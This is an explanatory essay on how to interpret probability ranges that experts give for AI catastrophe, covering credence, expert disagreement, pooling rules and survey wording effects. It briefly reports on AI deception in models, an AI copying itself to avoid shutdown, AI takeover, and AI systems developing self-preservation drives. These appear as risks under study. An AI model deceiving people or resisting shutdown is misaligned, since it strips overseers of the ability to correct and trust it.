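# What a probability range means when experts estimate AI catastrophe

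## Probability as degree of belief, and the kinds of range experts give

Journalists, survey organisations and colleagues often ask researchers how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, which may mean anything from a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity to human extinction. People informally call the answer p(doom) ("probability of doom"). It is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers give one number, while others give a range, such as "10 to 25 percent", or a bound, such as "more than 10 percent".

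Suppose an expert says that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is "between 10 and 25 percent". The expert might be reporting the figures of two camps of colleagues who disagree, or might think the evidence doesn't support any single number. A government that wanted to act on the statement would need to know which the expert meant, and couldn't tell from the words alone. It helps to understand what a single probability means before interpreting a range.

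### Credence, bets and expected utility

Philosophers call a person's degree of belief in a claim a *credence*, and they measure it from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). An expert who says "10 percent" as a personal judgment has a credence of 0.1.

The classic way to define that number is through bets. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary and one of the founders of this view, treated a credence as a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes your credence in an event as, roughly, the one price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket worth 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. So a person with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow thinks 10 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains.

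Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out after human extinction. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach avoid this problem by considering only the price a person regards as fair to both sides, whether or not any money changes hands.

Bets also give a reason for credences to obey the rules of probability. Suppose somebody gives 10 percent to extinction through AI, 10 percent to permanent disempowerment without extinction, and only 15 percent to one or the other. A bettor can sell this person a ticket on each outcome at 10 pence, buy a ticket on "one or the other" from them at 15 pence, and keep 5 pence whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences obey the rules, and philosophers call such credences coherent.

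Credences guide action through *expected utility*, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a safeguard uses up 15 units of value and fully prevents a catastrophe that would destroy 100. At a credence of 0.25, the expected loss without the safeguard is 25, so the safeguard is worth having. At 0.10, the expected loss is 10, which is less than the safeguard uses up, so it isn't worth having. The break-even credence is 0.15, which lies inside the imagined expert's range.

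*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says "70 percent chance of rain", it rains about 70 percent of the time. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, not of a single one. The statistician David Spiegelhalter points out in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024) that a temperature forecast can be compared with a true value, but a 70 percent chance of rain cannot, because it either rains or doesn't and there is no "probability-ometer" to measure the chance.

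### Why nobody can count AI catastrophes

Some probabilities come from counting. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. Frequentists hold that a probability is just the proportion of cases in some group that turn out a certain way.

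We can't find the probability of an AI catastrophe this century by counting how often one happens, because there is only one twenty-first century. When it ends, the frequency of AI catastrophe in it will be either 0 or 1. Likewise, if a fair coin is tossed only once, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted that probability doesn't apply to single cases, writing that the phrase "probability of death", said of one person, "has no meaning at all for us".

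Past cases can still serve as evidence, but somebody has to choose which ones. AI catastrophe could be grouped with new technologies going wrong or with catastrophes striking a whole species, and the two groups would suggest very different figures. This is the reference class problem, and it also affects more ordinary probabilities. Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, observes that he is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and that the chance of living to 80 differs between those three groups.

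When an event has never happened, a forecaster's record on other questions may help us judge their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried this approach with a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) answered questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero, so a good short-run record doesn't yet show whose figure for 2100 to trust.

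### Randomness and ignorance

Spiegelhalter likes to flip a coin in front of an audience and ask for the probability of heads. People happily say 50–50. He then flips it again, peeks, covers it and repeats the question. This time they hesitate before grudgingly saying 50–50. The coin has already landed, so this second probability reflects only the audience's ignorance of the result, not any remaining randomness.

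Most real cases combine chance with missing knowledge. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a six-sided die of which the player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but the markings on the hidden sides are fixed and the player doesn't know them. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly like the uncertainty about the hidden sides. Researchers may have evidence that a model keeps up deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time and still not know when a model would start deceiving people, or how society would respond.

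When an expert gives a range instead of a single probability, the range comes from something the expert doesn't know, from disagreement between people, or from the way the expert turned a judgment into figures. Randomness alone doesn't produce a range. A fair coin toss is as unpredictable as a two-way event can be, yet the chance of heads is a single number, 50 percent.

### Fixing the outcome and the deadline

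Another explanation for many ranges is that nobody has specified exactly which event the probability refers to. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague pundits by tying their forecasts to something objective, setting a deadline, and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is little use when the forecast is that everyone will die. Such a forecast can still be tied to something objective and given a deadline.

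People often give a p(doom) without saying which outcome or time period they mean. Isaac King's post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several possible meanings, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after somebody builds superintelligence. A reader's comment on the post illustrates the confusion this can cause. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90 percent, meaning the chance that humanity loses power to AI, while Bob gives 5 percent, meaning the chance that AI kills everyone. Bob privately considers loss of power 95 percent likely, so he and Alice nearly agree about that outcome even though their stated numbers are far apart.

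One person's figures can differ just as much. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out these estimates as a diagram. Reporting them as "20 to 46 percent" would combine answers to different questions into one range.

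Deadlines have a similar effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimated that if AI progress is rapid, the chance of AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity is 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median was 62 percent by 2050.

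Catastrophe and *existential* catastrophe need separating too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does it with the multiplication rule:

P(catastrophe and existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe)

If an expert gives a catastrophe a 20 percent probability and thinks one in ten such catastrophes would permanently end humanity's prospects, the existential risk from such catastrophes is 2 percent. The total existential risk may be higher, because people could also lose control of their future through gradual institutional change, without a catastrophe.

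The imagined expert might define the outcome precisely: by the end of 2100, AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive within a five-year period. The expert could still say "between 10 and 25 percent".

### What the two numbers could mean

With the question fixed, these candidates remain:

- *Spread across people or scenarios.* Some of the expert's colleagues say 10 percent and others 25, or the expert would say 10 percent if AI progress is slow and 25 if it is fast.
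- *Noise.* The expert has a rough hunch, and the particular figures come from a habit of rounding or from the way somebody worded the question.
- *Second-order uncertainty.* The expert has a probability distribution over what the probability is, and most of its weight falls between 10 and 25 percent.
- *Imprecise credence.* The expert's belief has no single value, and it takes a whole set of probability functions, with no weights on them, to represent it; the lowest gives 10 percent and the highest 25.
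- *Evidence gap.* The evidence for catastrophe carries a weight of 10 percent, the evidence against it carries 75, and the remaining 15 percent is ignorance.

These kinds of range are easy to confuse, even within a single study. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for a best estimate and a 90 percent interval around it. The middle 90 percent of the models' best estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, which is a spread across respondents. The interval each model gave expresses uncertainty about a probability, but a headline could call either one "the range".

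Noise and imprecise credence are also easy to confuse, because both leave the expert unable to give one firm figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes a belief from other people's attempts to elicit it and from the believer's own access to it. One person may have an exact credence of 0.14 but be bad at identifying it, while another may introspect well and have no exact credence to find. The difference shows in betting, where someone with an imprecise credence might buy the £1 ticket at 10 pence or less, sell it at 25 pence or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

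### Why the meaning changes the decision

The safeguard in the earlier example costs 15 units and prevents a loss of 100, so it breaks even at a probability of 15 percent. If the expert gives a range of 10 to 25 percent to express second-order uncertainty, spread evenly across the range, the expert's overall credence is the average, 17.5 percent. That is above the break-even point, so the government should buy the safeguard.

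Now suppose the range reports a survey in which nine colleagues said 10 percent and one said 25. The range is still 10 to 25 percent, but the average is 11.5 percent, and a government that trusts all ten equally should not spend the money. If the range is instead noise around a credence of 14 percent, the government should still not spend the money, but the decision is close, and the sensible next step is to ask the question more carefully.

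An expert can use the same sentence to report different kinds of range, and the kind affects how a government should decide. If the range is an imprecise credence, expected utility doesn't settle whether to adopt the safeguard, because some probabilities in the set favour it, others count against it, and there are no weights for averaging them. The government then needs a further rule, and a cautious rule and a hopeful one will lead to different choices. If the range reflects a gap in the evidence, research into the unsettled 15 percent may be worth more than an immediate choice.

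### The objection that these numbers are not about the world

Some critics think this takes the figures far too seriously. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a p(doom) only sounds like a claim about the world. If Graunt had doubled his estimate of child mortality, people could have found the mistake by checking the parish registers. But someone who gives doom a 30 percent chance can say that either outcome fits the estimate. Such a number can be tested only for coherence with the person's other probabilities, and 50 percent can pass that test as easily as 95. The essay doesn't reject subjective probability altogether, and it praises the researchers who bet early on scaling laws (regularities in how models improve as they grow) because those bets could have failed.

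A subjectivist can accept much of this. De Finetti opened a book on probability with the words "probability does not exist". Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"* that he meant nature doesn't contain probabilities in the way it contains masses and temperatures. For de Finetti, probability is the logic of coherent belief. On that view, "10 percent" expresses a degree of belief, so it isn't a defect that it doesn't measure the world.

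Subjectivists can still judge some probabilities to be better than others. According to Scientific American's essay, anyone 99.9 percent certain they can fly off a roof is a poor judge of probability, as trying it would show. The physicist E. T. Jaynes went further than de Finetti and held that two rational people with the same information should ideally arrive at the same probability. If Jaynes was right, experts who give different probabilities after reading the same evidence can't all have reasoned well, whereas on de Finetti's view they could all be reasonable.

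Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective view independently of de Finetti, observed that every decision is in a sense a bet. A government that decides by expected costs and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 15 percent, whether or not any official writes that down. The Cosmos Institute replies that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability, by backing several approaches at once and preferring cheap, reversible steps. That is good advice, but governments still have to decide how much to spend.

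The objection is right that nobody can yet check whether the imagined expert's 10 or 25 is any good, and the tournament results don't help. But the expert is still describing their beliefs and the evidence behind them. The essay also assumes that Bayesian credences must be precise, an assumption that an expert who answers with a range may reject.

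## Ranges that come from several experts or several scenarios

A range can be accurate without describing what any one person believes. If "between 10 and 25 percent" combines the estimates of two colleagues who disagree, each of them believes a single number and thinks the other's is wrong. If it combines one expert's estimates for slow and fast AI progress, the expert's overall credence lies somewhere in between. Where it lies depends on how likely they think fast progress is, which the range doesn't show.

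### How far apart the experts are

The best-known data on disagreement come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose short-run results came up earlier. From June to October 2022, domain experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters, debated their estimates in teams and revised them. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median domain expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and the chance of human extinction at 6 percent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 percent and 1 percent. Few people changed their minds, and the two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent.

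"Experts" here means the experts who signed up and stayed. About half of those who signed up dropped out. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on AI risk.

The tournament also produced a much narrower range. For total extinction risk, the top of the superforecasters' 95 percent confidence interval was only about twice the bottom. But that interval shows how precisely the researchers know the group's median, not how unsure each superforecaster was. Individual answers varied far more widely.

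### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether the two sides disagreed just because they hadn't talked for long enough about AI in particular. They brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read, forecast and argued by text and video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

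The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. These small changes were not all due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public began giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

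Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. The researchers asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

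The groups came much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction. The concerned group's median was then 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30. Both groups thought AI would very probably be better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. So a good part of the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent is disagreement about timing, which a headline range would hide.

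### Why they stay apart

Ideal reasoners who shared their evidence for months should have moved closer to agreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier to do when nobody will check the forecast for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This reading is reasonable, but someone who sincerely thinks the danger comes later would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

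Experts may also start from different pictures of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always switch them off. People in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety literature. Across the whole sample, 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

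Field thinks this suggests that better explanation of basic safety concepts would help. It might, but the correlation could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about one in ten invitees replied, and most of the few safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship. The participants in the 2023 debate also knew the arguments well and still disagreed.

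If experts do fall into two clusters, one near 10 percent and the other near 25, the middle of the range may be misleading, because there may be no expert who believes the probability is 17 percent.

### Ranges that depend on a scenario

A wide range can come from one person, without any disagreement among experts. The 2026 survey quoted earlier on rapid progress was the ninth wave of a panel that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Between May and June 2026, the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

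The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert estimate was 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress. Forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

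"2 to 10 percent" is therefore a pair of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes something about the world. To get one overall probability, we need to know how likely each scenario is. The rule is the law of total probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, given rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe, given slow) × P(slow)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. If rapid progress has a 30 percent chance and slow progress is the only alternative, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.044, or 4.4 percent.

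The same sum can settle the safeguard decision for the imagined expert, who says 10 percent if progress is slow and 25 percent if it is fast. If fast progress has a 30 percent chance, the expert's overall credence is 14.5 percent, just under the 15 percent at which the safeguard breaks even. If the chance is one in three, the credence reaches 15 percent. So the government should ask this expert how likely fast progress is, because the range doesn't include that probability.

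People can easily drop the conditions on a figure when they repeat it. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years, "under current trajectories". Without that phrase, an estimate of what happens if nothing changes reads as an unconditional prediction.

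The panel's figures also don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five. A world where progress happens to be slow might be safer for other reasons too, such as AI being harder to build than people thought, and a government that slowed progress by law wouldn't automatically create those other conditions.

### Why the medians don't add up

The 4.4 percent is only an illustration, because it combines medians as if they were one person's beliefs. The panel also answered the question with no scenario attached, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives those medians. If a single expert held all these numbers, and slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, we could work backwards to the chance that expert gives rapid progress:

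| Catastrophe by | If slow | If rapid | No scenario given | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

The last column should be the same in every row, since progress by 2030 is either rapid or it isn't, whatever deadline we pick for the catastrophe. Part of the mismatch may come from worlds in between slow and rapid. But medians would cause trouble even without them. Take three experts, each of whose beliefs are perfectly coherent:

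| | Chance of rapid progress | If slow | If rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Expert B | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Expert C | 80% | 5% | 50% | 41% |
| Median | 30% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |

Putting the first three medians into the formula gives 4.4 percent. The median of the experts' actual overall credences is 2.8 percent, and their average is 15.3 percent. The safe method is to apply the formula separately for each person and then combine the results. This requires each person's own probability for rapid progress. The panel's earlier published figure can't replace these individual probabilities because it came from a question about how panellists would vote, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out.

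### Turning two experts into one number

A government may want a single probability from experts who disagree. Statisticians call combining the experts' numbers *pooling* and have two standard ways to do it.

*Linear pooling* averages the experts' probabilities, so equally weighted estimates of 10 and 25 percent give 17.5 percent. *Logarithmic pooling*, also called geometric pooling, uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For two equally weighted experts, it converts both probabilities to odds, multiplies them, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. Estimates of 10 and 25 percent become odds of 0.111 and 0.333. Their product is 0.037, and its square root is 0.192, which converts to a probability of 16.1 percent.

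The difference between 17.5 and 16.1 is small. The gap is much larger if we treat the final medians from the 2023 debate, 20 percent and 0.12 percent, as the estimates of two experts. Linear pooling then gives about 10 percent, and logarithmic pooling gives 1.7 percent. A safeguard that cost 5 units to prevent a loss of 100 would be worth having at 10 percent but not at 1.7 percent.

The rules give different results because the linear pool barely changes when a small probability becomes even smaller. If the sceptic said one in a million instead of 0.12 percent, the average would still be about 10 percent, while the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.05 percent. If one expert says exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the other says, which is a serious problem in a field where some people do say zero.

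Logarithmic pooling, however, handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both experts learn something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Under linear pooling with fixed equal weights, the debate's two medians give 16.8 percent if the experts update first and 18.3 percent if they pool first.

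Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right pooling rule depends on why the experts differ. Averaging is correct when one of two accounts of the world applies and we don't know which. Logarithmic pooling is correct when, for example, both experts are repeating the same evidence. If they have independent evidence, neither rule works, and the correct method is to multiply their odds and adjust for the starting probability they shared, so that it isn't counted twice.

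That last case can take the answer right outside the range. Say both experts started at 5 percent, and each then found separate reasons for worry that took one to 10 percent and the other to 25. Someone who knew both sets of reasons should be more worried than either expert, and the formula gives 41 percent. If both had started at 50 percent, each would have found separate reasons for reassurance, and the same two reports would combine to under 4 percent. (Dempster's rule, another method, combines weights of evidence instead of probabilities.)

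Pooling has a decent record on questions with known answers. On the tournament's 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, although extending the current trend did about as well. But pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent, so any average of the two would have been far too low.

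### Pooled forecasts from AI models

AI models now produce such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard launched in September 2026, pools the forecasts of four leading models. Each model does its own web research every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

At launch, the pooled chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The human panel's estimates for 2050 and 2100 were much lower, at 2 and 5 percent. Harford reports a pooled chance of under 5 percent for 2050, perhaps from a later weekly run.

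The 6 percent is the median of four models' forecasts for 2050, which ranged from 1.5 percent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the midpoint of the middle two, so those two must both lie between 4.5 and 7.5 percent. Three models therefore roughly agree, and the median doesn't show that Opus 5 is far lower. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and they have probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

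AIRO also asks for conditional forecasts. Each model's forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 on the condition that AI capabilities six months ahead would be at the 75th percentile of that model's own capabilities forecast. It's hard to know how far to trust that increase. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

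### Keeping the disagreement

The alternative to pooling is to keep the estimates separate. Under this proposal, a government that hears 10 percent from one expert and 25 percent from another keeps both in a *credal set*, the unweighted set of probability functions that represents an imprecise credence. It then checks which choice is best under each. A 5-unit safeguard would be worth buying at either probability, so the government could buy it without deciding whom to believe. With the original 15-unit safeguard, the government would at least know that its choice depended on which estimate it accepted.

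The main argument against pooling the estimates is that it requires weights, and nobody has good ones. Short-run accuracy in the tournament did not show whose long-run figures to trust, and weighting everyone equally is also a choice. A pooled figure of 10 percent can also mean either that everyone said 10 percent or that half the group said 20 percent and half said close to zero, and a government might reasonably want to know which.

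But a credal set also loses information, because it is the same whether nine experts say 10 percent and one says 25, or one says 10 and nine say 25. Outliers are a bigger problem. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. If the set included both estimates, almost no costly safeguard would be clearly worth having or clearly not worth having. The government would have to decide which experts to leave out, and leaving an expert out amounts to giving them zero weight.

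## Ranges produced by rounding, wording and survey design

Some of the difference between two experts' figures may not be disagreement. If both believe the probability is 14 percent, one who rounds to the nearest ten will report 10 percent, and one who rounds to the nearest five will report 15. Their figures may also differ if one answers a yes-or-no question and the other divides points among a list of outcomes. A single expert can produce a range by answering in both formats. If "between 10 and 25 percent" arose this way, its width comes from how experts reported their beliefs.

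Specifying the outcome and the deadline prevents the noise that a vague question causes, but other sources of noise remain.

### Rounding

When asked for a probability, people rarely give a number like 13 percent. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, studied the Health and Retirement Study, a large US survey that asks older people for the percent chance of various future events. Most answers were multiples of five, except near 0 and 100, where people answered in steps of one percentage point.

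Manski and Molinari treat each answer as an interval instead of a point. They estimate the interval's width from how coarsely the person rounds across many questions. If someone only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, "50" could stand for anything from 25 to 75. If all of a person's answers are multiples of ten, "20" stands for 15 to 25. If they are all multiples of five but some aren't multiples of ten, "20" stands for 17.5 to 22.5.

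The imagined expert's "25" isn't a multiple of ten, so this expert probably rounds to the nearest five. The lower end could then be anything from 7.5 to 12.5 percent, and the upper end anything from 22.5 to 27.5 percent. The range the expert had in mind might be anywhere from 10 to 20 percentage points wide.

Rounding doesn't always matter to a decision. The 15-unit safeguard from the earlier example breaks even at 15 percent. If an expert who rounds to tens answers "20", their credence is at least 15 percent, and the government can go ahead. But if an expert who rounds to fives answers "15", their credence could be anything from 12.5 to 17.5 percent, and the government still doesn't know whether to go ahead.

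Whole percentages are too coarse for very small risks. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 but has to answer in whole percentages must choose between 0%, which means extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is ten times their actual estimate.

The setting may also affect how much people round. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, people speaking to a live interviewer by video were more likely to give numbers ending in 0 or 5 than people filling in a web form. Those questions weren't about probabilities, but experts often give their p(doom) in live conversation, such as on podcasts or on stage.

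Manski and Molinari's method needs many answers from the same person, and most experts publish only one or two, so it's easier to ask them whether they rounded. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) asked older Americans without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. The researchers then asked whether each answer was exact, rounded or approximate. People whose answers weren't exact gave the number or range they'd had in mind.

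Nearly half the respondents had a range in mind, and almost a third of the rest had rounded. Somewhat more than a third of the sample therefore meant exactly the number they first gave. The follow-up questions distinguish rounded precise credences from imprecise ones, which look identical in the first answer. Similar questions would be easy to add to a survey of AI experts.

### When "50 percent" means "no idea"

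When a survey asks for a probability, many people answer 50 percent. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* that many of them are using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which can mean that they don't know. The excess of 50s was smaller when respondents marked their answers on a printed scale from 0 to 100 than when they supplied a number themselves.

A few such answers can change an average a lot. Suppose eight respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and two say 50 percent because they have no idea. The mean is 18 percent, which is enough to justify the safeguard, although nobody has given a reason to think the chance is above 10 percent. The median is still 10 percent. So it matters whether a survey reports means or medians, and whether respondents could tick "don't know".

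### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most striking evidence on wording comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The respondents were 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to Williams, who wrote up the tournament with the institute. Their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

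The institute then asked the same group the questions in a different format. It first showed them examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI-caused extinction fell to 1 in 30 million. The new estimate for extinction was smaller than the earlier 5 percent (1 in 20) by a factor of 750,000.

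At least three things changed at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered:

- People wrote odds instead of percentages.
- They had just read a list of examples that included very unlikely events.
- They were answering for a second time, which may have hinted that their first answer was wrong.

The examples probably had some influence on the answers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in which the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thinks they may be poor judges of small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

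The smaller figures aren't obviously more accurate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in the 78 years between the survey and 2100. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but a 1 in 15 million chance would make us more than a thousand times safer, before adding any danger from nuclear weapons or AI. Many respondents seem to have had no stable number in mind in either format.

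Reference points can also help. In the interview, Rodriguez guesses that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting is below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changes her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger puts the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. One example is weak evidence, but Karger's colleagues are running a large experiment on similar questions with known answers to find out which format makes people more accurate.

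When the interview came out in September 2024, the institute had not repeated the test with superforecasters or domain experts. Experts who have had a p(doom) for years would probably move less than the public did, and superforecasters have more practice with small numbers. But even a tiny fraction of the public's shift would matter. If a new format lowered AI experts' estimates by a factor of ten, their tournament median for AI-caused extinction would drop from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, slightly below the superforecasters' figure.

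A change of format could therefore explain why two surveys disagree, but it's a poor explanation for disagreement within one survey. In the 2023 debate, the concerned and sceptical participants answered the same questions in the same format, and the concerned group still finished at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent.

### Sharing 100 points among five categories

The list of possible answers can also influence how people answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MIT study quoted earlier arrived at its figure of 18 out of 24 risks with at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. They completed three rounds between September and November 2025, each rating only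 the risks they knew about.

They didn't give the probability of a catastrophe directly. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert with no idea who spread the points evenly would give "catastrophic" 20 points. The panel's actual averages for the five most severe risks were not far from that:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
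|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

*Partition dependence* is the tendency for people's probabilities to depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Fox and Clemen (2005) demonstrated it in five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They think a typical person starts by giving every listed option an equal probability and then adjusts too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it affected even leading decision analysts.

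A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an expert's credence in a catastrophe is 4 percent, but the answer ends up a quarter of the way towards an even split. If only one of the *n* categories counts as a catastrophe, then:

reported probability = ¾ × credence + ¼ × (1/*n*)

| Categories offered | Even split | What the expert reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (catastrophe or no catastrophe) | 50% | 15.5% |
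| 5 | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.5% |

Three surveys would produce a range of 5.5 to 15.5 percent even though the expert has the same precise credence throughout. Asking a yes-or-no question would not fix this, because an even split between its two answers is 50 percent.

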